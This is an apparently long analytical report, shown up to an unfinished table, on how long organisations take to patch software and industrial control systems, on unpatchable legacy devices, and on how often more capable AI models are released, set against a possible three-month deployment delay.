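*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) shows where delays arose in 132 patching tasks at two organisations in Australian healthcare. A state health agency had outsourced the patching of operating systems on 1,500 servers to a US multinational, and staff from both met every two weeks to coordinate the work. In an earlier study, researchers observed 51 of these meetings over nine months. The 2022 follow-up drew the delayed tasks from meeting records covering more than four years.

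Coordination problems were the most common cause of delay. Most delays happened during deployment, when staff install the patch and restart the machine, rather than during earlier assessment or testing.

One task from June 2018, replacing old versions of Internet Explorer on a group of servers, was planned to take a week and took 11 months. In September, a team at the health agency had yet to approve the contractor's quote. In October, people at the meeting were still asking whether the team had approved it, and the contractor still had to supply a list of the affected servers. Another task involved service packs, bundles of updates that the servers needed before many newer patches would install. It was also planned to take a week, and it took a year.

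The researchers chose delayed tasks, so their results don't measure how often patching runs late. Outsourcing also creates coordination work that a hospital with its own IT staff would avoid. But similar problems appear elsewhere. Rickard Carlsson, Detectify's chief executive, told Help Net Security that a public body's security team may know exactly what to change and still have to wait because another department owns the system, a purchase needs approval or the service can't stop.

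A deployment delay gives enterprises more time, but another three months would not have fixed the Internet Explorer problem if nobody had approved the quote. An early warning could help if managers used it to approve the spending, find the affected machines and book the downtime before the patch arrived.

### What an average hides

Some of the delay is deliberate, because many organisations collect patches and install them together in a regular maintenance window. If a company does this every 60 days, a patch released the day before a window waits one day, and a patch released the day after waits 59. The average wait is about 30 days, but about half the patches are still waiting 30 days after release. A company that installed every patch exactly 30 days after release would have the same average.

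Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, proposes a method for checking how much such a schedule matters. In the underlying model, defenders update their protections and attackers change their techniques in response. The defence is within its capacity if small disturbances die out over time, and beyond it if they grow with each window. The method calculates the largest attacker pressure the defence can withstand, first if patches arrive continuously (L<sub>continuous</sub>) and then if they arrive on the real schedule (L<sub>calendar</sub>). The "calendar discount" is the share of capacity lost to the schedule:

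(L<sub>continuous</sub> − L<sub>calendar</sub>) / L<sub>continuous</sub>

The average wait was 30 days in every case, but the discount was 17.4% for two-month windows, 5.2% for monthly ones and 1.3% for a two-week schedule. These percentages come from invented cases, not real companies, and they depend on how fast attackers adapt. When Omelchenko varied that speed sixteenfold, the discount stayed above roughly 12% for two-month windows and between 3% and 8% for monthly ones. Installing patches on one group of machines after another did not automatically remove the loss.

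An average can also mix two separate processes. A company might fix urgent flaws in 3 days and routine ones in 60, then report a single figure in between that describes neither. Omelchenko recommends reporting the two separately. If a flaw became public during a deployment delay, we would want to know which process the operator would use.

### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA changed its patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04. It replaced a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems and another that had set the same deadline for every known exploited vulnerability (KEV). CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the change, saying it may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

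The deadline now depends on four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out as a decision table:

- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
- Can people reach the machine from the internet?
- Can attackers automate the exploit?
- Would a successful attack give them total or only partial control?

Depending on the risk a flaw poses, a federal agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to fix it, or can wait until the next scheduled system upgrade, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. For the most dangerous flaws, the agency must also check for signs that an attacker has broken in, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* explains. In August, CISA gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that attackers could exploit remotely. It allowed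 two weeks for a flaw from 2015 because an attacker could use it only after getting into the machine some other way, according to ComplianceHub.

According to VulnCheck, agencies have 180 days from the directive's publication, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the government's programme for approving cloud services, set the same date for providers to adopt its matching rules.

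Deadlines don't show how fast organizations actually patch. Under the old KEV directive, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek. The new rules' three-day deadline is also much shorter than the time patching usually takes. In the 2025 Qualys data, 60% of KEV instances were still open a week after detection. The new rules are more realistic than this comparison suggests, because they reserve the shortest deadline for the most dangerous flaws and let agencies postpone many others.

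The directive does not bind private companies or local utilities, though CISA strongly encourages critical infrastructure operators to follow it, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. A city water company does not violate it by taking two months to fix a flaw that federal agencies must fix within three days.

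## How long industrial control systems take to be patched

Operators can meet CISA's shortest deadlines only if they can install a patch and restart the machine within days. In a power station or a chemical plant, the restart may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, which can be a year away. Even then, many owners don't update their controllers. Sensors inside plant networks have detected controllers that still have flaws their manufacturers fixed five or even ten years earlier.

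### Getting one patch into a plant

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a programmable logic controller keeps a reactor cool by opening and closing a valve. The controller's maker has just released new firmware, the software built into the device, to fix a serious flaw.

Before installing new firmware on a controller, plant staff have to check whether it works with the rest of the control system. The controller exchanges data with operator stations and other equipment, often from different companies, and a change to one can break its connection to another. The system's supplier may therefore approve a patch only for particular combinations of hardware and software.

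The law may require controllers that run hazardous processes to use safety-certified firmware, but Microsoft (2023) points out that not every release is certified. aDolus, the security firm that worked with Microsoft on its research, writes in *The Wretched State of OT Firmware Patching* that certificates are expensive, so makers often don't obtain them for every version. The owner may have to skip some patches and wait for the next certified version.

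The change then needs sign-off from the plant's operations, safety and maintenance staff, and often from quality and compliance as well, according to *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026). All three authors work for infraone, which sells security services to industrial companies.

Engineers also test the firmware, ideally on a spare controller, because the maker can't test it with the control program written for this reactor. In *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, a post for the security training organisation SANS, Parsons calls published severity scores useful guidance but says patching also requires engineering analysis and close coordination on safety.

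Installing a patch is risky because the controller normally has to restart to load the new code. If the controller operates a reactor's cooling valve, for example, nothing adjusts the valve during the restart unless the plant has a standby unit, so the operators stop the reactor first. *ICSPatch* (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023) describes a way to patch industrial devices without a restart, but the usual method still requires one.

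A failed patch can also cause trouble after the restart. If the new firmware misreads a temperature sensor or loses a setting, the valve may stay closed and the reactor may overheat. A separate safety system should shut the reactor down before anyone gets hurt, but the emergency stop can still ruin a batch and halt production. The aDolus post gives more ordinary examples, such as logs moving through a sawmill and cars partway through a paint line.

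Engineers save the old firmware, control program and settings before installing a patch. Afterwards they check readings, alarms and valve movements, and restore the old version if something is wrong. The shutdown has to be long enough for both the installation and a possible restoration. Restoring the old version can be difficult on old equipment because the original installation media may no longer exist, Solsona Zea and colleagues warn.

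For *The complexity of security patching processes within the OT landscape*, Schraven (2024) watched a supplier carry out several rounds of patching at a logistics company that handles bulk liquids. Most of the company's industrial systems had no internet connection, and suppliers brought software on USB sticks. Staff made a last-minute risk assessment before giving a supplier a work permit.

The company had 31 suppliers of industrial systems but weak central control over them. Similar equipment at different sites could come from different suppliers with different patching schedules. Patch records were inconsistent, and some suppliers resisted patching. Much the same coordination problems slowed server patching in Australian healthcare, where fewer companies were involved. Schraven also suggests that more frequent patching might reduce technical malfunctions, so leaving a working system unpatched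 may be less safe for production than it seems.

According to aDolus, the drug maker AstraZeneca estimated in 2006 that safe patching takes 34 working days, or about seven weeks, if nobody is idle. This runs from a patch's release to its installation on the most critical device, which companies usually patch last. The estimate is twenty years old and comes from one company, but it is one of the few attempts to measure how long careful patching takes.

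### Waiting for a planned shutdown

Seven weeks is optimistic for equipment that can stop only during a maintenance window. Microsoft says most facilities have "annual or bi-annual" outages that allow patching, though "bi-annual" could mean twice a year or every two years. Solsona Zea and colleagues describe windows that are months or a year apart.

Suppose preparation takes AstraZeneca's 34 working days, or 48 calendar days, and the plant installs patches only during outages. A patch released less than 48 days before an outage can't be installed until the next one. If patches are released at random times of year, the waits are as follows.

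| Time between outages | Average wait | Longest wait | Share of patches installed within 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 139 days | 230 days | 24% |
| 1 year | 231 days | 413 days | 12% |
| 2 years | 413 days | 778 days | 6% |

If systems are patched only during annual outages, a three-month delay would be long enough to install about 12% of patches, even if each patch were available on the first day. Eliminating preparation time, including testing, would raise that share to only 25%, because most of the wait is for the next outage.

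A plant can patch sooner by bringing an outage forward, which means losing production, or by patching a standby controller and switching over to it. The evidence suggests that many plants don't use their outages for patching, which delays patches further.

### Four years of internet scans

The most detailed longitudinal evidence comes from *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020), which followed more than 10,000 internet-connected industrial devices over four years using data from Shodan and Censys. These two search engines continually scan the internet and record which devices respond. Many industrial devices include their firmware version in the response.

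The researchers checked whether owners had updated their devices by looking for firmware changes between December 2015 and March 2020, which required recognising the same device in later scans. They identified Siemens and Allen-Bradley controllers by serial number. Tridium devices, which manage heating and other building systems, do not report a serial number, so the researchers used the name that the owner had given each device.

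| Manufacturer | Devices with at least one observed update | Devices replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium | 22.3% (Shodan), 29.6% (Censys) | 5.7% |

Dodson and colleagues found that fewer than 25% of all the devices they studied ever received an update. Among the controllers that run pumps and machines, fewer than 2% did. The researchers suggest that building systems are more likely to be updated because one contractor often maintains the entire system and can test an update with everything connected. A contractor who looks after a single machine in a factory may have no responsibility for the equipment around it.

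These figures show how many devices got an update, but not the patch lag. The researchers will also have missed some updates, because many devices were not visible for the full four years. Only 40% of the Siemens controllers in the Shodan data were present for more than a year. Even if the researchers had missed nine out of ten updates, about 95% of the Siemens controllers would still have gone without one.

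Exposed devices may not represent the rest well. Makers advise against connecting controllers to the internet, so owners who do so may also be careless about patching. Nearly 60% of the Allen-Bradley devices used mobile networks, which suggests they were more likely to be at remote sites, such as pumping stations, than in staffed plants. Scans also can't detect devices behind a firewall, and Shodan and Censys checked only the standard network port for each protocol, so they may have missed up to half of the exposed devices.

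Dodson and colleagues nevertheless expect the general pattern to hold for unconnected equipment, whose updates may also have to go through a system integrator, wait for an outside technician and pass tests with the rest of the plant. This is reasonable, but the scans cannot test it. The exposed devices matter for judging a deployment delay even if they are unusual, because they are the easiest for an attacker to reach.

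Counting every open port found in a scan as an exposed controller could also overstate the total by a factor of six. In June 2019, a Shodan search for a port that industrial equipment commonly uses returned 55,989 results, but only 8,501 of them answered in the industrial protocol.

### What sensors found inside plants

Microsoft used sensors inside its customers' industrial networks to detect devices that internet scans miss. The sensors recorded the maker, model and firmware version of widely used controllers, and aDolus matched each version with its known flaws. Microsoft reported in October 2023 that more than 60% of the controllers ran firmware with eight or more exploitable flaws. Some of the fixes had been available for over five years. If every owner had installed the latest firmware, the share of controllers with no known exploitable flaw would have risen from 4% to 40%.

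The aDolus post says that updates for the 60% had been available for more than ten years. This runs together two of Microsoft's findings. The ten-year figure comes from a separate analysis, in which more than half of the devices had over ten flaws although much safer firmware had existed for a decade. Microsoft broke this down for three unnamed devices:

| | Units still on old firmware with more than 10 flaws | Age of the much safer version |
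|---|---|---|
| Device A | 56% | about 10.5 years |
| Device B | 48% | about 10.5 years |
| Device C | 55% | about 8.7 years |

Each row is roughly one point on a survival curve. For Device A, 56% of units were still unpatched after ten and a half years. The share is probably higher among units already in service when the safer version came out, since newer units would normally have arrived with it installed.

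Microsoft also counted industrial devices more generally. Customers had patched 7% of them and left another 32% unpatched even though fixes were available. That means they had patched about 18% of the devices they could have. By comparison, the enterprises in the Qualys data had closed 91% of their known exploited vulnerabilities after a year. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too wide for that to fully explain it.

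Owners had good reasons for some of the delay, but Microsoft found that many of the old fixes included versions with full safety certification. If most plants have an outage every year or two, a controller that is eight years behind has probably been through several outages when it could have been patched.

Eric Byres, who wrote the aDolus post, calls this more of a people problem than a technical one. He suspects reluctance to touch anything that works, lack of awareness and procrastination. Dodson and colleagues are more sympathetic to owners. They searched 70 million posts on hacker forums and studied a year of activity on 120 decoy devices, and found little sign that criminals were interested in industrial controllers or knew how to attack them. Security equipment for a controller could cost as much as the controller itself, so an owner who saw little danger might reasonably have decided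 not to buy it.

The second explanation fits the evidence better for the years before 2020, but it depends on attacks remaining rare. One obstacle the researchers identified is that learning to attack industrial systems takes a lot of effort. AI-generated scripts of the kind US agencies warned about in August 2026 reduce that effort. A deployment delay might persuade some owners that the danger has changed, which would help if they patched during their next outage, but it would do little for an owner whose next outage is ten months away.

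### What companies say they do

Managers' survey answers are easier to collect than firmware versions but less reliable. The security company TXOne Networks surveyed 150 senior executives in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia for its 2024 report. According to SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns*, 85% of their organisations did not patch industrial systems regularly, and most installed patches quarterly or less often.

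The answers match the plant procedure fairly well. Nearly 60% of respondents said they patched during planned downtime, 55% tested patches in a controlled environment first, and 41% waited until vendor support was available. When asked about the main obstacles, 47% mentioned disruption and 48% mentioned a lack of staff or expertise, and more time alone would not solve a staff shortage.

"Quarterly or less often" sounds much faster than the eight- and ten-year delays in Microsoft's data, but both could be true. An executive may be thinking of the Windows computers that operators use, which are easier to patch than the controllers, and a company that patches something every quarter may still leave most of its devices unpatched. The survey therefore doesn't show what share of a plant's controllers would be safe after three months. TXOne recommends "virtual patching", a way of blocking attacks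 without changing the device, and has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary patching is difficult.

### Patching a system or replacing it

So far we have assumed that the maker still issues patches for the version a plant uses. Once the maker stops supporting that version, the owner can't get further fixes without an upgrade. While a patch changes the software within a version, an upgrade moves the plant to a new version or generation of the control system. This can involve new servers, operator stations and controllers, and engineers must retest the control of the whole process.

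Solsona Zea and colleagues say that industrial owners are tied to a vendor's firmware for 15 to 30 years. They describe plants that still run Windows XP on their supervisory servers and 2009 firmware on their controllers. The 15-to-30-year range comes from their experience as consultants, and they cite no data for it.

Replacement rates from internet scans give some support to the claim that industrial control devices stay in use for decades. If owners replaced every device after 20 years, they would replace about 5% each year. Dodson and colleagues found that owners had replaced between 1.3% and 5.7% of devices over the whole study. The true rate is higher, because their method misses some replacements and they did not observe every device for the full four years. Even so, replacement still appears to take decades.

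A deployment delay of a few months cannot cover an upgrade cycle of that length. It could help a plant that has nearly finished an upgrade. For most others, it matters more whether a patch exists for the version they have now.

The delay may also produce many patches at once. Some of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview make industrial automation products, and Solsona Zea and colleagues expect these companies to release many critical firmware patches in a short period. One advantage of waiting for a maintenance window is that a plant could install several patches in one outage, but its engineers would have to test them all beforehand.

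### The patching rule for the North American grid

Electricity companies in North America have a legal deadline for dealing with patches under CIP-007, a reliability standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the US, NERC's standards need approval from FERC, the federal energy regulator.

Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), from the regional body that oversees compliance in Texas, sets out the core of the current version, CIP-007-6. For the equipment the rule covers, a company must:

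1. Identify the sources it will monitor for security patches.
2. Check at least once every 35 days which newly released patches apply to its equipment.
3. Within 35 days of completing that check, install each applicable patch, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan.

A company can comply without patching by making a mitigation plan. It must set out in the plan what it will do about the flaw and by when, and then carry the plan out. Under Texas RE's *CIP 201*, either a record of the installation or a dated plan counts as evidence. A company might plan to install the patch at next year's outage and, until then, block the network traffic an attacker would need.

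If a patch comes out just after one check, the company has up to 35 days to complete the next check and another 35 to act on the result. This maximum of 70 days fits within a three-month deployment delay, but a company could meet every deadline and still not have installed any new patches by the end of the three months.

That flexibility is sensible, because a rule that required installation within 70 days could force a company to shut down equipment the grid needs. But it also means that compliance with CIP-007 does not show that grid operators patch within 70 days. Showing that would require data on how many patches they installed, how many they put into plans, and the dates in those plans.

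A commentary published on Energy Central also criticises the rule for taking time away from more important work. A company must install every applicable patch or mitigate the flaw it fixes, even if that flaw poses little or no risk to its equipment. CISA's new directive for federal agencies avoids this problem by giving the most dangerous flaws the shortest deadlines. If AI leads to many more patches, treating them all alike will waste more time.

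CIP-007 is due to change, but too late to affect the delays discussed here. FERC's order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (March 2026) approved 11 modified standards on virtualization, which means running several computers as software on one physical machine.

Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-007 among the standards with the most significant operational changes and says companies' patching programmes must account for virtual systems. The modified standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

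The current rule also leaves out flaws that have no patch yet. *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), from ReliabilityFirst, another regional body, explains that the requirement covers only vulnerabilities that a company learns about through the release of a security patch. The 35-day periods therefore don't start until the supplier releases a patch.

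## Devices that cannot be patched

Legacy devices are equipment still in service whose maker no longer issues patches or never did. If an AI model is held back for three months, or even three years, the owner of a legacy device still cannot patch it and can only use the time to isolate or replace it.

A device may lack a usable patch for any of four reasons, some of which affect nearly new equipment.

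### Four reasons for having no patch

Some devices cannot be patched because their maker has ended support or gone out of business. ASKI Energy, now owned by the engineering company ABB, made two small industrial controllers, the ALS-Mini-S4 and ALS-Mini-S8. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability discovered in End-of-Life ASKI Energy industrial controllers* reports that their built-in web server doesn't check who is connecting, a flaw with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. The flaw has a 2025 CVE number, but it won't be fixed because support ended in 2022.

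A maker may also leave a particular flaw unfixed in a product it still supports, for example because the flaw is in somebody else's component. In September 2026 CISA published two advisories on lwIP, a free library that many small devices use to communicate over a network. One flaw could let an attacker run code on the device. The fix was a change to the library's source code, according to Trout Software's *ICS Security Advisories* (2026). As with the flaws in the imaging library DCMTK, owners have to wait for the maker of their device to build in the change, and they may not know whether the maker ever will.

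Sometimes a fix exists, but installing it would break the maker's software or void a certification or warranty. The Rotherham NHS Foundation Trust, which runs a hospital in the north of England, had this problem when Microsoft stopped routine security updates for Windows 10 in October 2025. The trust had moved about 98% of its Windows machines to Windows 11. It could not move the rest because the software that came with its medical equipment did not work on Windows 11, according to Digital Health News' *Medical device suppliers stalling NHS upgrade to Windows 11* (2025). Suppliers said a new version would have to pass strict checks by the UK's medical devices regulator. Some of the equipment was only three years old. Microsoft sells extended updates for Windows 10, so a hospital can keep patching these machines for longer.

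Finally, the weakness may be in the design. On American freight trains, a device on the last car exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. The messages include a checksum, a number calculated from the content to detect transmission errors. Anyone can calculate it, so it does not show who sent the command. An attacker with a suitable radio could send brake commands, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025). The flaw affects every version of the protocol and equipment from at least three manufacturers. No single manufacturer can fix it, because a device that required proof of identity would also reject genuine commands from locomotives using the old protocol.

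Neil Smith, one of the researchers who reported the train flaw, said an attacker could use it from a long distance with equipment costing under $500. But CISA's Chris Butera said an attack would require physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw. Of the three requirements Butera listed, an AI model could most easily remove the need for deep knowledge of the protocol.

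### How common each problem is

EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) gives the best recent figure for abandoned products. In 7.5% of advisories on industrial flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025, the product had reached the end of its life and no fix was coming. The report also found that 45% of the advisories recommended a hardware upgrade as the remedy.

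Dragos (2026), an industrial security company, found that 26% of advisories in 2025 contained neither a patch nor any other mitigation from the vendor. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) puts the share at 25%. The share without a patch must be at least that high, since the figure excludes advisories that offered only a workaround. If the two companies studied similar advisories, flaws without a fix in supported products are more common than flaws in abandoned ones.

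Both companies counted advisories, so a product with fifty units in service has the same weight as one with fifty thousand. Abandoned products are also likely to be undercounted, because fewer people look for flaws in them. Studies that use only CISA's industrial advisories miss even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* (2026) reported that only 22% of industrial flaws in 2025 had a CISA advisory, and EmberOT put the figure at 17.5%.

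Advisory counts are least useful for certification problems and design weaknesses. A flaw counts as fixable once the maker has released a patch, even if a plant can't install the patch without losing its safety certificate. A design weakness may get only one CVE number no matter how many devices it affects, as the train flaw did. Design weaknesses are probably the most widespread of the four problems. In guidance that MeriTalk reported in February 2026, CISA said secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades but most of the industry has not adopted them.

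In *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) examined all 1,391 entries on CISA's KEV list of flaws that attackers already use. They found no vendor advisory for 11.3%, typically because the software had reached the end of its life. Only 13.4% had specific instructions for protecting a system without patching it. They estimated that about two thirds of the entries could affect industrial sites, but mostly through ordinary software such as Windows. They classified only two entries as industrial control software, so these percentages describe a plant's workstations better than its controllers.

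Most unfixed flaws may never cause harm. EmberOT found that only 29 of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical were on the KEV list, and Dragos considered 27% of vulnerabilities not worth fixing. These figures are a good reason not to treat every unpatchable device as an emergency. But the KEV list records only attacks detected so far, when attacking industrial equipment took more skill. It can't show which flaws attackers would use if they could use a new model to do much of the work.

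### Unsupported systems in hospitals and utilities

Hospital figures range from 2% to 96%, mainly because they count different things. In a 2026 survey of 551 healthcare professionals in the US, UK and Germany by the security company RunSafe (Infosecurity Magazine, *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks*), 28% of respondents said their organisation used medical devices past the end of support (HIPAA Journal). *Your Hospital's Tech Debt Is A Silent Patient Safety Crisis*, an article by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, gives two more figures, one of them from a US government report. McKeon reported an older count by the security company Armis.

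| Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Hospitals running any outdated operating system or software with known flaws, 2023 | US health department, cited by Oliver Wyman |
| Over 30% | IT assets past the end of their life in several regional health systems | Oliver Wyman |
| 28% | Survey respondents whose organisation uses medical devices past the end of support, 2026 | RunSafe |
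| 20% | Connected medical devices on unsupported operating systems | Armis |
| 2% | Windows machines at Rotherham that could not move to Windows 11 | Digital Health News |

A hospital with a single outdated computer counts towards the 96%, so that figure is a poor measure of how many machines are vulnerable. The Armis and Oliver Wyman figures are closer to what we need, but they come from the companies' own data and may not represent hospitals in general.

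HIPAA Journal also reported that 44% of respondents ran end-of-support devices with known, unpatched flaws. This probably means 44% of the 28% who had end-of-support devices, or about 12% of all respondents, because the share with unpatched end-of-support devices can't be larger than the share with any end-of-support device.

The evidence for utilities is more indirect. In April 2026 Censys surveyed the Rockwell (Allen-Bradley) controllers it could reach online. The MicroLogix 1400 was one of the two main product families, and many of those units ran end-of-sale firmware with limited security support (*Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLC Exposure*, 2026). Factories and other businesses also use these controllers, so we can't use this survey to calculate a percentage for water or power companies.

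### Why replacement is slow

Isolating a device that cannot be patched makes its flaw harder to reach but does not remove it. An owner can also put a gateway in front of old equipment to check incoming commands, but the gateway does not protect messages outside its coverage, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Replacing the device is the only way to remove the flaw, provided the new device has a better design.

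Operators told CISA that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component. Some of the cost is for faster hardware. Certain protection messages in electrical substations must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and an old device may be too slow to check a digital signature in that time. Operators also worried that an expired security certificate could cause a device to reject a critical safety message.

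The train radios show how long replacement can take. According to SecurityWeek, Smith found the flaw in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it to the Association of American Railroads (AAR) in 2005. Smith said the AAR wanted proof from real trains, which would have been dangerous to obtain. The AAR disputed his public claims in 2016.

In April 2025 the AAR chose a new radio standard, according to Ondas' *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol* (2025). Ondas led the standard's development and estimates that railways will have to upgrade 70,000 systems. SecurityWeek expected the upgrades to start in 2026, but SC Media's *CISA* cited Smith as saying that the new systems would not be ready until 2027. SecurityWeek gives no completion date or total cost. At least 21 years will have passed between the first report and the first replacement. Much of that time went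 on a dispute about whether the flaw mattered, which better evidence of the danger could have shortened.

Ordinary computers are much easier to replace. The Rotherham trust upgraded about 7,000 devices in three years, and 30–40% of them needed new hardware. If those 7,000 were the 98% that moved to Windows 11, the other 2% would be about 140 machines. One supplier quoted £25,000 to make a single device compatible. At that price, all 140 would cost £3.5 million, though many might cost less. The trust would have to find the money and wait for suppliers to pass the regulator's checks before installing anything.

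### How much equipment changes during a delay

Industrial systems last 20 to 30 years, according to Briefly's *Cyber Insights 2026*, close to the range that Solsona Zea and colleagues gave. If a utility has 1,000 controllers that each last 20 years and replaces them at a steady rate, it replaces 50 a year, or 5%. During a six-month delay, it would replace 25, or 2.5%.

| Equipment life | Replaced in 3 months | Replaced in 6 months | Replaced in 1 year |
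|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 15 years | 1.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 20 years | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 25 years | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

The utility would have replaced those 25 controllers anyway, and even this small improvement may not reduce the number of unsupported devices. Suppose the maker supports each controller for 14 years, and the 300 oldest are out of support at any time. During the six months, the utility replaces 25 of them, but another 25 reach 14 years old, so 300 are still unsupported.

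A special programme can go faster. At the usual 5% a year, railways would replace 3,500 of their 70,000 systems annually. To finish in five years, they would have to replace 14,000 a year, four times as many. Even at that rate, 90% of the old systems would still be in service at the end of a six-month delay.

### Are old devices isolated?

Some operators say that old equipment is safe because outsiders can't reach it. Four studies have measured how much industrial equipment is visible from the internet: Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026), Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) and Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026). The largest count is more than 100,000 times the smallest.

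| Source | Devices found | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparitech | 179 | Suspected industrial devices answering on the standard port for Modbus, a common industrial protocol |
| Censys | 5,219 | Systems that identified themselves as Rockwell/Allen-Bradley devices, April 2026 |
| Bitsight | About 170,000 a month | Internet addresses answering in any of 13 industrial protocols, 2025 |
| Palo Alto Networks | Nearly 20 million | Devices "related" to operational technology, 2024 |

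Bitsight's count is the most useful for industrial equipment as a whole, because it covers many manufacturers but includes only devices that respond in an industrial protocol. Palo Alto Networks' total more than tripled in a year, from 6 million in 2023. Bitsight's count grew only 13% during 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a broader definition or better detection may explain much of Palo Alto Networks' increase. Bitsight had expected its count to pass 200,000 in 2025, but it stayed fairly flat.

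None of these totals measures how many of the exposed devices are unpatchable. Bitsight's researchers warned that "these aren't just forgotten legacy systems", because owners also keep connecting new equipment. About half of the exposed devices in Bitsight's 2025 data used Modbus or Niagara Fox, a protocol for building systems, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). Ordinary Modbus doesn't require senders to prove their identity, so even a new, fully patched device may accept commands from an unknown sender.

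The counts also don't show what share of all industrial equipment is exposed. Most of it may well be out of reach of an internet scan, but attackers can do harm without reaching most of it. About three quarters of the exposed Rockwell devices in the Censys scan were in the US. In some of the attacks on water systems that CISA described in July 2026, intruders locked operators out of their controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026).

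A device that is invisible from the internet may still be reachable through the office network. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81% of its assessments. Its customers are not a random sample, but they were at least concerned enough to pay for an assessment. In 73% of all the break-ins it has investigated, attackers had obtained credentials for a remote-access connection or for a computer that staff use as a gateway into the plant, and a firewall does little to stop someone who logs in with valid credentials.

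An attacker could send commands to the train radios over the air, without an internet connection. SecurityWeek reported that somebody disrupted 20 trains in Poland in 2023 by broadcasting an unencrypted radio stop command.

Complete isolation can also make a device less useful. Rotherham keeps its outdated medical equipment in a quarantined part of the network. James Rawlinson, the trust's director of health informatics, said that if something went wrong, staff would have to disconnect those devices from the data network, and a cardiology system might then be unable to read patients' pacemakers.

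## How often more capable models appear

A three-month delay is about a quarter of the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's two latest whole-numbered models. It is also long enough for the lead on a widely used index of AI ability to change nearly twice. The release interval depends heavily on what counts as a new frontier model, and these two comparisons use different rules.

| Rule for a new model | Release interval |
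|---|---|
| A new whole version number | 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then 13 months to GPT-6 Astra |
| A record score on a general index | About 7 weeks (median, February 2024 to June 2026) |
| A new top model from the same developer | 7 weeks for OpenAI, 6 weeks for Anthropic (averages, November 2025 to September 2026) |
| A doubling in the length of hacking tasks a model can complete | 4.7 months, and possibly less since April 2026 |

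### Version numbers and record scores

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. The interval between these numbered versions has more than halved, but developers choose their own version numbers. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024 outside the GPT numbering, had already delivered more than two thirds of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

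Models can be compared on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scores about 126, o1 143 and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI, which produces the index, measured how long each top-scoring model kept its lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Many of those changes were small. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, even one well within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. In its earlier analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, was still narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, but Fable 5 was narrowly ahead in its September data.

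Steps between leading models have become faster but smaller, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. To allow for the smaller steps, we can count a new leader only when it beats the last one counted by at least three points. In the September data, the leaders after GPT-5 are then Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro, at intervals of 103, 79 and 77 days. This change alone makes the release interval closer to three months than to seven weeks.

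### Launches by OpenAI and Anthropic

The next table lists the two companies' most capable models since November 2025 and leaves out smaller versions, such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 Mini. The dates up to July come from Epoch AI's data, except the date for Mythos Preview, which comes from Anthropic's announcement. The September dates come from AFP, 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* and Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*.

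| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Index score | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
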